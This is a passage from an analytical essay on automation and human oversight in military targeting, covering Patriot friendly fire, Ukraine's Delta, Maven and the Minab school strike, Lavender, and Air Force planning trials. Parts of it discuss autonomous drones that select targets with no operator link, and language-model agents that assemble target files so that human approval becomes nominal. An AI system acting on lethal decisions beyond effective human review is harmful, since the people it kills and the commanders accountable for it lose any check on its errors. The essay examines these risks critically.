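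If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course could leave them more trusting than no course at all. The study gives reason to worry about this but doesn't prove it, because the researchers did not assign people to different levels of knowledge, and their subjects were members of the public who risked nothing by being wrong.

### Tired people make mistakes too

Defenders of automation can cite Patriot's record against missiles in the same war. The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot had certainly or probably stopped all nine ballistic missiles aimed at areas it was defending, and none caused damage or deaths. In 1991, a single Scud had killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks in Saudi Arabia. The nine interceptions could easily have saved more people than the two mistakes killed, although nobody can know where the missiles would have landed.

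People also made mistakes in 2003 that Patriot's software did not cause. In a third incident, a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. Hawley himself supports a high level of automation against a mass ballistic missile attack, where operators who distrust the software and intervene too much can also get people killed. Drone swarms pose the same problem.

These are good arguments for automating much of air defence, but a separate check can still be useful. Suppose the person in the earlier example is exhausted, approves only 90 per cent of the true alerts and lets through 40 per cent of the false ones. The share of false alerts among those approved still falls from 68 per cent to 48, because she makes different mistakes from the software. A well-rested officer who always agrees with the screen adds delay without improving accuracy. An army could do better by giving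 him a telephone, a flight schedule or another sensor, if the attack leaves him time to use it.

### Who takes the blame

The Army's board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case, because he had not stopped the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair. He believed the director's evidence looked clearer to the board than it had at the time, because the board knew how the flight ended.

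In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure he had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and its builders. The tactical director fits this description fairly well. He gave the order, but other people had chosen the automatic mode, the standby procedure and the length of his training.

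*Machine Failing* (2024), which traces military accidents to flaws in how the services buy and develop software, discusses the Patriot losses alongside the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain, in which ten sailors died. The Navy initially blamed the crew, but later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software.

Sometimes the person deserves much of the blame. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. One hit its target, whose crew ejected, and the other missed, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the aircraft had appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown" and that the team in its command centre mistook them for anti-ship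 missiles. The wrong identification therefore came from the team rather than the software.

Investigators found faults in the ship's IFF equipment and in its system for locating friendly forces, according to Task & Purpose. They also criticised sailors at several levels for relying too much on the ship's technology and failing to speak up. But Breaking Defense (2025) reports that they blamed the captain most, because his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to the crew. The Navy later spent $55 million correcting deficiencies in the Aegis weapon system. The captain's responsibility for ignoring good evidence doesn't excuse the people who sent him to sea with faulty equipment.

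### Three aircraft over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, early in the US war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15Es over Kuwait, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM, the US command for the region, said it was investigating the cause.

In an early report, *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, people familiar with the loss of the F-15Es told Air & Space Forces Magazine that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible and that a ground-launched missile, such as a Patriot, was no longer the leading theory. It was unclear whether the F-15Es' transponders were on. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, still listed the losses as friendly fire without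 giving a cause. None of these accounts attributes the losses to automated targeting, so the incident is not evidence that software misled anyone.

The US lost an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December after another American aircraft fired on it. The pilot ejected and was in good condition. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reported that the investigation was still under way and that the Pentagon would now say "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire". To learn whether these losses resemble those of 2003, investigators would need to find out what label the shooter saw, where the label came from, and whether anyone had separate evidence that the aircraft was friendly.

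## Delta in Ukraine: command software built during a war

Unlike NGC2, which the US Army tested on training ranges, Ukraine's orchestration software, Delta, was developed in combat. In 2014 a volunteer group called Aerorozvidka was flying reconnaissance drones over eastern Ukraine to find targets for the artillery. Each sighting passed through a chain of radio calls before it reached a gun, and by then the target had often gone. Delta began as a digital map that the volunteers built to avoid this delay, on which one soldier could mark a target and the others could see it.

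*Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, dates the map to 2016, while Averre (2026), in *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback*, dates it to 2015. Yaroslav Honchar, a co-founder of the group, told Méheut and Konovalova (2026), for the New York Times report *Ukraine’s Most Potent Weapon*, that NATO paid for the work and that the Ukrainian army clung to paper maps for years. The army changed its mind in 2022, after Honchar used Delta in nearly encircled Kyiv to find weak points in the Russian advance. The Defence Ministry took over the software in 2023. In August 2025 it ordered every level of the armed forces to use Delta as their only operational tool for exchanging data, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI war room just got real* (2025).

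### What soldiers put in and get out

Delta takes in drone video, satellite images, radio intercepts, acoustic sensor data and intelligence from allies. Civilians can use a chatbot called eVorog to add what they see, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Soldiers get a map on a phone, tablet or computer, along with live video and alerts when something enters a zone they have chosen. Delta also exchanges data with TOPAZ, the Polish software that directs some of Ukraine's howitzers.

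Delta keeps everything, unlike Lattice, which deletes a track that no sensor has updated. An officer showed Méheut and Konovalova the record of a Russian howitzer, which listed when it was first sighted, which Ukrainian units had attacked it and how often. The next crew can therefore avoid wasting a drone on a gun that is already wrecked. However, users have to check how old a marker is.

Each object on the map also has a picture and details of its source, so a user can contact the person who reported it. A call like this exposed the mismatch in the launcher story. The source details make such calls easier, but a crew in a hurry can still skip the call.

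Drone crews book their flights in a part of Delta called Mission Control, which looks like a spreadsheet. They enter the time, place and type of mission so that they don't jam one another or compete for the same radio frequency. Another part, UA DroneID, shows crews whether a drone is Ukrainian, as identification friend or foe (IFF) systems do for aircraft.

### A soldier by a tree line

Méheut and Konovalova watched one target go through the system. In an underground command post, screens showed live drone video with frames around what the drones had found: green for Russian equipment, blue for Ukrainian forces and orange when it was hard to tell them apart. A frame flashed red around a Russian soldier running along a tree line. A duty officer logged the soldier's coordinates in a computer, and a diamond appeared on every nearby unit's map. Within minutes three attack drones were in the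 air. The first missed, and the officer sent the location and a video of the attack to drone teams from two other units.

The software flagged the man and copied the marker to other units' maps. People did the rest, including entering the coordinates, so even this chain was only partly machine-to-machine. The orange frames are good design because a soldier who sees one knows the identification is doubtful before anyone launches a drone.

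According to CSIS, one hit by a first-person-view drone, a small craft whose pilot steers by its camera, still takes three to six people. A typical mission on either side needs a pilot for each drone, someone to watch the sensors and the jamming, an engineer to prepare the explosive and a commander to decide whether to attack. In Anduril's Texas demonstration, one technician controlled four drones. Jamming, hand-fitted explosives and enemy fire probably explain part of the difference.

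An observer who served with the US-led group supporting Ukraine described for the Modern War Institute how units share reports directly in Delta. In the US Army, a report usually goes up to a headquarters, which assigns a weapon and sends the task back down, and each handover adds time and "another chance to lose context". With Delta, a drone from one unit, an analyst in another location and a weapon from a third unit can all work from the same record. However, fewer people check the report along the way, and any mistake in the record reaches all three.

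### How fast and how many

The most useful figure on speed comes from a battalion chief of staff in Ukraine's Khartiia Corps, who told Méheut and Konovalova that artillery once needed at least 20 minutes to fire its first rounds after a unit reported an enemy position, and now needs three to five. Unlike most of the US Army's claims, this one measures an interval with a defined start and end, but it is one officer's estimate and excludes the time taken to notice the target. The Ukrainian news site NV then applied this artillery figure to drones in its headline, *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes*.

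Lieutenant Colonel Yurii Myronenko, a deputy defence minister, made a much larger claim. Business Insider's *Ukraine's digital war tool cut the time between finding and striking* reports him saying that before Delta, it could take up to 72 hours to get from detecting a target to relaying the data for a strike. Going from 72 hours to four minutes would be a 1,080-fold improvement, but that compares the old method's worst case with an ordinary case of the new one. By the chief of staff's figures, the improvement is about fivefold, which is easier to believe and still enough to hit a gun before it moves.

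The Defence Ministry publishes more about volume. It counted about 105,800 drone hits in January 2026 and 257,264 in October, Averre reports. Over roughly the same period, the number of mission results soldiers entered in Mission Control rose from about 196,000 a month to more than 1.8 million, according to Ukrinform's *У Mission Control за вересень зафіксували понад 1,8 мільйона виконаних місій* (2026). Records grew ninefold while hits grew less than two and a half times, so much of the increase probably came from units recording more of what they did. Many of the recorded missions were not attacks. By 1 October the system held records of nearly 3.6 million reconnaissance missions, just over 3 million strikes and about a million supply flights, according to bigmir)net's *У DELTA зафіксували понад три млн місій з ураження цілей* (2026).

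There is better evidence for these hits than for most wartime claims. Crews upload a video of each hit, which is checked by specialists at Brave1, a government programme that connects soldiers with arms makers. Checking every video is feasible even at October's rate. At two minutes each, 257,264 videos would take about 8,600 hours, or a month of full-time work for about 54 people. As Averre points out, a hit doesn't necessarily mean that the drone destroyed its target.

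Units earn points for verified hits and exchange them for new equipment. This gives crews a reason to film everything, which improves the record, but also a small reason to strike when in doubt, unless the specialists who watch the videos deduct points for wrong targets. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026) breaks 408,000 hits down by type of drone but gives no number for Ukrainian drones hit by mistake, which those specialists are well placed to count.

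The videos also train software. Avengers, the ministry's program for detecting targets, analyses more than 100,000 video streams a month, and its developers have about five million labelled battlefield images, mostly from Delta. Denmark and Britain have arranged to train their own systems on this archive. CSIS writes that Avengers can tell decoys from real targets, but gives no error rate.

### Svod and Glaz/Groza

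Russian military scholars admitted in early 2025 that their forces were one and a half to two years behind Ukraine in software of this kind, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*. Russia's official response is Svod, which Defence Minister Andrei Belousov announced that August. According to www1.ru (2025), he called its combat trial a success in December and said it would connect officers from platoon level upwards in one protected network. C2COE, a NATO centre that studies command and control, judged from the available reports that Svod mostly filters data and ranks targets. Nobody outside Russia has confirmed how well it works. An earlier Russian network built for similar purposes went into production by 2018, and reports from the field described unreliable links and little resistance to jamming.

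Glaz/Groza is less ambitious, and soldiers already use it widely. A drone operator puts the crosshair on a target and clicks once. Glaz, the program on the drone's controller, works out the coordinates and sends them to a teammate's tablet, where Groza calculates how to aim the gun. A fire direction officer then sends the result to the crew. When the first shell lands, the drone operator moves the crosshair to the crater, and Groza calculates the correction. According to CSIS, the time from detection to impact has fallen from hours to a few minutes.

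If that is right, Russian gunners using a much narrower tool are about as fast as the Khartiia battalion. A good part of the time saved may therefore come from one short link between a drone's camera and a gun's firing tables, and little from connecting a whole army. Delta's wider map has other uses, such as finding the nearest crew or avoiding shooting down a friendly drone.

Before these tools spread, Russian soldiers relied on consumer apps. They planned with AlpineQuest, a mapping app for hikers, until a doctored copy began sending out their locations and files in early 2025. They shared drone video on Discord, a chat service for gamers. The Russian government banned Discord in 2024, but many soldiers kept using it through workarounds.

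### The V2U and who picks its targets

A person decides whether to strike in all of these systems, with one suspected exception, the V2U, a Russian attack drone that entered combat in February 2025. Just Security cites Ukrainian intelligence as describing the drone as autonomous and writes that it can "reportedly" select and attack targets alone. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon.

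The firmest evidence comes from Ukrainian specialists' physical examination of intercepted V2Us. They found no communication parts through which an operator could control the drones, but did find a computer able to run object-recognition software. Ukraine has an interest in the result, but any other laboratory with a wreck could check for a radio.

Without a radio, nobody could have steered the drone after launch, but somebody may still have chosen its target, as people do for cruise missiles. As further evidence of autonomy, CSIS cites V2Us in combat that flew through jamming, appeared to select targets by themselves and used visual markings to coordinate in groups. But a witness who sees a drone turn towards a lorry can't tell whether its crew loaded a picture of that lorry, a description of lorries in general or a point on a map. Under the Pentagon's definitions, only the general description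 would clearly make the drone autonomous. Investigators would need the drone's software and mission files to determine which one the crew used.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia has come closest, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The first claim fits the evidence better.

If the Ukrainian account is correct, the V2U carries out the whole kill chain itself, with no link to an operator that could be jammed. This also means that a commander who learns that its target is an ambulance can't call it back. CSIS reports that Russia has kept developing the drone despite civilian casualties. Ukraine is moving in a similar direction. Dozens of its units fly a drone that its maker calls autonomous, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), though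 CSIS describes the AI functions in routine Ukrainian use as narrower, such as recognising targets and helping with navigation.

### Who should own the software

Army Secretary Driscoll told the Senate in May 2026 that Delta connects every drone, sensor and weapon in a single network, and added, "Ours does not." *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, blames the way the Pentagon builds software. It argues that the Pentagon starts from grand concepts such as JADC2 and spends years pushing them down to users, while Delta and Glaz/Groza started from what soldiers at the front lacked.

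Russia's failed network supports Bondar and Mande's argument, but the comparison makes the volunteers look better than they should, because large programmes that fail are remembered more than small apps that soldiers tried for a week and deleted. Delta also had help from above. NATO paid for its early development, and the whole army began using it only after an invasion and a ministerial order. Bondar and Mande acknowledge that Ukraine also had the advantage of being able to build from scratch around modern drones and connect older equipment later.

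Bondar and Mande also complain that each American drone maker supplies command software that works only with its own drones, and they name Anduril's Lattice and AeroVironment's AV_Halo COMMAND. This claim is too strong for Lattice, because Anduril publishes its developer tools, and at least 20 companies had to connect their products to Lattice at Falcon Peak. The vendors' best answer is that open tools make ownership of the software unimportant, because anyone can connect to it.

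The answer holds until the army wants to change supplier, because the open tools that make it easy to connect a drone to Lattice don't make Lattice easy to replace. Ukraine flies around 400 types of drone. Suppose an army with that many needs a small program, called an adapter, to connect each type to its command software. If the army owns the data format, a new supplier can adopt it and all 400 adapters keep working. If the old supplier owns the format and won't license it, engineers must rewrite all 400. At two weeks each, that is 800 weeks of work, or about four months for a team of fifty in the middle of a war, and the old supplier knows this when it sets its price.

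Bondar and Mande want the government to own this layer and companies to write it. They argue that something this important should not belong to a private company, just as the nuclear arsenal should not, because a chief executive might change his mind or an ally might refuse a particular vendor. The nuclear comparison is a stretch because the software also does routine work such as scheduling supply flights, but the worry about a chief executive is reasonable. An army could address most of that worry by owning the data format, the records and the right to run the code if the supplier leaves. It would also need engineers who understand the code, and CSIS found that state management had made it harder for Delta to hire them. Even so, Delta developed faster under the ministry than it had under the volunteers.

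Ukraine owns Delta but still depends on companies. The software runs on servers in other countries, which protects it from Russian missiles, and many soldiers at the front reach it through Starlink, the satellite service of the American company SpaceX. In October 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy warned that Starlink was cutting out on drones flying at 130 to 161 kilometres an hour, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Fast-Moving Drones Face Starlink Shutdowns at 130–161 km/h, Zelenskyy Warns*. On 24 October the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine announced that the service was back to its earlier speed. The problem affected fast drones and not Delta's map, but Ukraine could not have fixed it by rewriting Delta.

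## Maven Smart System and the 2026 war with Iran

Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon, is the closest American counterpart to Delta. Staff can use it to find a target, choose a weapon, get approval and order the strike. US forces relied on it in the 2026 war with Iran. On the first day of that war, American missiles killed more than 150 people at a school. Published accounts differ on what part the software played in that strike.

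### From labelled video to a strike order

Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work set up Project Maven in 2017 to bring machine learning into military operations. In Iraq and Afghanistan, drones had recorded more video than analysts could watch, and some of it was never reviewed. Satellites made the backlog worse. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an executive at the satellite company Maxar said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir soon took over as the main contractor.

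Maven at first aimed to recognise objects in images. Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) describes how Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the project, then moved it from helping analysts towards connecting them with the people who fire weapons. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps tested new versions about every 90 days in exercises called Scarlet Dragon.

Maven now shows many kinds of data on one map. CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision programs draw a yellow box around anything that may be a target. A user who selects the box gets a ranked list of aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, with the time, distance and fuel each would need. The strike request then goes up the chain of command in the same program.

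| Step | What staff used to do | What Maven does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Watch video and count vehicles | Labels possible targets | Check the labels |
| Nominate | Copy the details between systems | Puts the target on a shared map and list | Decide whether it is a valid target |
| Match a weapon | Look up what is in range | Ranks the options | Choose one |
| Approve | Pass the request along by hand | Sends the request to the approver | Approve or refuse |
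| Assess | Collect reports of the damage | Shows video and stores the reports | Judge the result |

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, and that "humans were literally moving detections left and right". According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*, Chris Brose, now at Anduril, wrote in 2020 that service members called the retyping "hand jamming" and "fat fingering". Cukor estimated that his colleagues spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

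If Cukor's rough figure is right and software did all the gathering, the same staff could spend 33 times as long analysing each target, or analyse 33 times as many targets without spending less time on each. Maven makes either possible, and commanders choose between them.

Since late 2024 Palantir has also been able to offer large language models on classified networks. Analysts can ask them questions in plain English or use them to look for patterns across thousands of detections. An unnamed official at the agency that runs Maven's image recognition told the journalist Katrina Manson that these models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. As with the Army's claims for NGC2, it is unclear which part of the work these figures cover.

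### Twenty people and two thousand

Maven's best-known productivity figure comes from Probasco's study. Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many regard as the most efficient targeting cell in American history. The 2003 cell had more than 2,000 staff, while the corps used about 20.

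Probasco was studying how soldiers, officials and companies had managed to build such a system inside the Pentagon. Her team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. Many of these people had helped to build Maven, so they had reasons to think well of it. The study doesn't define "performance" in this comparison or give any target numbers, times or error counts, so a reader can't tell whether the small cell was as accurate as the large one or only as fast.

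The staff of the 2003 cell were also looking for real targets in a war, while the corps was practising. Satellites and networks improved in the twenty years between, so some of the saving would have come without Maven. The count of 20 leaves out people who worked elsewhere. At least 21 companies contributed software, and some of their engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises.

The hundredfold figure is a ratio of two head counts, and no published test supports it. Maven could still have saved a great deal of labour, since software that gathers data can replace people who did that work.

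According to Probasco's interviews, the soldiers noticed that the algorithms got worse when the weather changed, and operators sometimes switched them off. Unlike the Patriot crews of 2003, who had learned to trust their system, these soldiers knew enough to recognize the software's mistakes and had time to notice them.

Their caution was reasonable. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. CSIS says that Maven has improved dramatically since the exercises but gives no newer figure.

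Army leaders wanted to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, counting targets both chosen and dismissed. Twenty people sharing that work would each make 50 decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds. If two people had to look at every target, each would have 36 seconds per target.

### A permanent programme

On 9 March 2026, nine days after the war with Iran began, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a formal place in the Pentagon's budget. His memo gave officials 30 days to move oversight of Maven to Stanley's office. For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related program, the Joint Fires Network. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it had roughly 80,000 a year later, based on Palantir's claim that the number of users doubles every six months.

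Bondar and Mande of CSIS doubt that Maven suits the central role the memo gave it in linking the services' sensors and weapons. They argue that Maven displays intelligence about the enemy but wasn't designed to plan missions, keep aircraft apart or direct thousands of drones, tasks that Delta partly handles. The Navy and Air Force are building their own systems alongside Maven.

### A thousand targets in a day

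The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, and more than 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). O'Connor (2026) reported in Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the total was 13,000 after a month.

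Stanley told a Palantir conference that Maven combined radar signals, images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, he said Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and proposed how it should attack and with what munitions.

How much of the pace came from the software is unclear. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads CENTCOM, described the campaign as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, when Maven did not exist. The two comparisons contradict each other if both count strikes, but they may count different things, such as targets prepared and bombs dropped. A thousand strikes also require aircraft and missiles, which Maven does not supply.

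The reported role of language models is also vague. Maven's language model was Claude, made by Anthropic, which was by then in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use it. CSIS says news reports have described US forces using Claude through Maven in Iran. That could mean anything from summarising documents to proposing targets.

Cooper said in March that AI tools let "our leaders" decide faster than the enemy can react, which implies that people still make the decisions. Hegseth gave a more direct assurance that AI was not making lethal decisions. Congress has not been able to check these claims. When asked whether a person always takes part in approving strikes, Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said, "I don't have that kind of fidelity into it," according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*.

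By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that his forces had mostly run out of targets on their list, but the war continued. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". A faster kill chain lets an army hit the targets on its list sooner, but the strikes still have to destroy things whose loss would change the enemy's mind.

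### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, while children were in class. The local prosecutor's final count is 156 dead, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). They were 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child.

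Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. Other totals are higher, including 182 from Iranian state media. In the prosecutor's count, 73 of the pupils were boys, although many reports describe the site as a girls' school.

President Trump at first blamed Iran. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary US military investigation had found otherwise. American forces were attacking an adjacent Iranian base that had once included the school building. CENTCOM officers had worked out the coordinates from outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. CNN reported the same, citing two people briefed on the findings.

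The data was many years out of date. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a September Bloomberg investigation that drew on officials involved in the Pentagon's review. By 2017 the school apparently had separate entrances and was walled off from the base. A satellite image from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main target database, so the people who built the target list never received the correction.

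The Pentagon had not published its findings as of 26 November. Investigators gave CENTCOM their results in April, according to KEYT, a Californian broadcaster. An official attributed the delay since then to the need to look further, because the failures went back years. Another official told CNN that CENTCOM had "locked down the investigation". In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect publication before the midterm elections on 3 November.

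In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, because the school was clearly identifiable and the failure to update the database went beyond negligence. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible. Human Rights Watch (2026) had argued in March that relying on old intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require of an attacker.

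### How much the software had to do with it

Erfan's headline says the Pentagon blames AI, but the article describes several compounding failures. Officials listed old intelligence, old imagery, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, and CENTCOM's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from that office reviewed the Minab site.

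Two accounts of what the software did suggest different remedies. In Bloomberg's account, staff used Maven to build and check target lists in minutes instead of hours, and some of them expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag Minab. In CNN's account, relayed in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts telling staff to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources said officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike.

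Both could be true if the alerts were in a program other than Maven, or if they appeared earlier and staff dismissed them before Maven received the target. If the software gave no warning, engineers can add one. If it did warn and officials overrode it, they would probably override another warning too, and the remedy is a rule that holds a target until someone has checked it again. The unpublished report may show which happened.

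Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added features to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies people have missed. The addition shows that such a check was feasible, but doesn't prove that the company had previously promised one.

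Other unnamed sources blame people, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Semafor says an internet search could have prevented the disaster, since even Iranian business listings showed the school. Some targeting experts draw a similar lesson and want more automation, The Decoder reports. A program could compare every target with a public map and send any mismatch to a person.

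The evidence so far supports them on one point, that the failure began with a missing link between machines. The 2019 correction was in one database while planners used another, and a machine-to-machine connection would have carried it across. But an analyst had to notice the playground in 2019 before there was a correction to send.

Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting and civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that relying on old imagery was common, but that a first image is "just the start" of the work on a target. He called the strike a failure of basic targeting doctrine. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such mistakes often come from unchallenged assumptions, and that AI that copies existing procedures "can speed up that type of error".

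Time pressure is a weaker excuse here than it is for a crew facing thirty drones, because the building could not move. At an hour per target, 20 people working ten hours a day could recheck 1,000 targets in five days. The hurry came from the campaign's timetable, after an order in late February for an extensive assault. A commander who had to start on a fixed day could have left the unchecked targets for the second week.

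### Lavender and the twenty seconds

The war in Gaza had already led to a dispute over how briefly officers reviewed targets before approving strikes. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, that an Israeli program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some of his six sources, all Israeli intelligence officers, described spending about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that it was a man, although the army knew from a sample that about 10 per cent of the names were wrong. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, and confirming that a target was male would not have shown whether he was one of them.

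The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that its rules require analysts to check each target independently. Both sides could be describing the same software, since a database that combines sources can also produce a list of names, and a rule requiring checks doesn't show how long officers spent on them. Logs of when officers opened and approved each file could show that. There is no public figure for the time anyone spent on Minab. The facts there were also much easier to check, because a recent photograph could show a playground but not whether a man belongs to an armed group.

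### What an approval covers

An officer who approves a strike can judge from the facts in the file whether the attack is lawful and worthwhile, and she can also check whether those facts are right. Maven makes the judgment much easier by putting everything she needs on one screen, but this convenience can make the facts look as if someone has already checked them. At Minab, an officer who took the file as given would have seen a building on a military base, an ordinary target in a war, and could have approved the strike even after careful thought.

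Commanders have always signed files that other people prepared, and no general in 2003 went through the raw images himself. Each of the 2,000 staff in the old targeting cell, like the clerks who retyped fire missions, was a second reader who might recognise a football pitch, though most probably never had a reason to object to anything. An army that hands their work to software needs to add deliberate checks, and CENTCOM had only one person left in the office that might have provided them.

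Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that an officer's approval loses more of its value when agents built on language models assemble the target file. Such an agent can decide which sensors to consult, which reports to trust and when it has enough evidence to recommend a target. Suppose a drone sees four vehicles, a patrol reports "a small convoy" and an intercepted message suggests a different number of trucks. The agent reconciles the three, and the officer sees one conclusion. Most of the judgement went into reconciling them, so her approval comes too late to affect it. Davidovic concludes that some of these agents can't be justified in lethal operations for the foreseeable future.

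Her argument is strongest when the officer can't see how the agent reached its conclusion. An agent could list the reports it rejected and explain why, which a tired human staff might not do. The officer would need time to read the list, but commanders have mostly used the time that software saves to strike more targets. Feldstein told O'Connor that operators' time to review targets is "exceedingly small", and that mistakes will follow.

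An army could test whether its officers check target files before approving them. Airport security systems sometimes show screeners a false image of a weapon to see whether they catch it. Staff could do the same in an exercise by putting 20 false target files among 1,000. Each would describe a clinic or a school as a barracks but include a recent photograph showing what the building really is. The number of false files an officer rejects would show whether the officer is checking the facts (18, for example) or only signing (none). Staff could then repeat the exercise with ten minutes per file, then two minutes, then 20 seconds, to find the pace at which officers stop rejecting the false files.

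## Software that plans the attack: Air Force trials and language-model agents

Maven can rank the weapons that could hit a target. Since 2025 the US Air Force has been testing software that plans more of the attack, including the route, the refuelling and the jamming. It calls the trials Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each one, programmers spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building tools for battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft during an operation. The Air Force then compares the tools' work with that of people working without them.

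### Ten plans in eight seconds

The tools in the first trial, in April 2025, made a staff's decisions seven times faster, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. The task changed in each later trial, so the results don't form a series:

| Trial | Task | People alone | With software | Workable plans |
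|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Software about level with people |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Write whole plans | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | People 48%, best tool 97% |
| MASH, May 2026 | Identify, match and plan | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six tasks in that time | No figure |
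| DASH, July 2026 | Recommend actions and plans | No figure | No figure | No figure |

Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the trials, said at a conference that people took 16 minutes in DASH 2 and the software took 8 seconds, which makes the software 120 times faster. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) compared the time per option and calculated that it was 400 times faster. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, said recommendations came 16 times faster, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. He didn't explain this lower figure, but it would make sense if it included the time a person takes to read the options and choose one.

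Reviewing so many options creates more work for battle managers. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), from the Department of War (the name the Pentagon adopted in September 2025). That is some 300 solutions per problem, and a battle manager who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes for a single problem. She will read only the top few, so the software's ranking largely determines which one she chooses. The tools often gave reasons for their rankings, but these help her assess only the options she reads.

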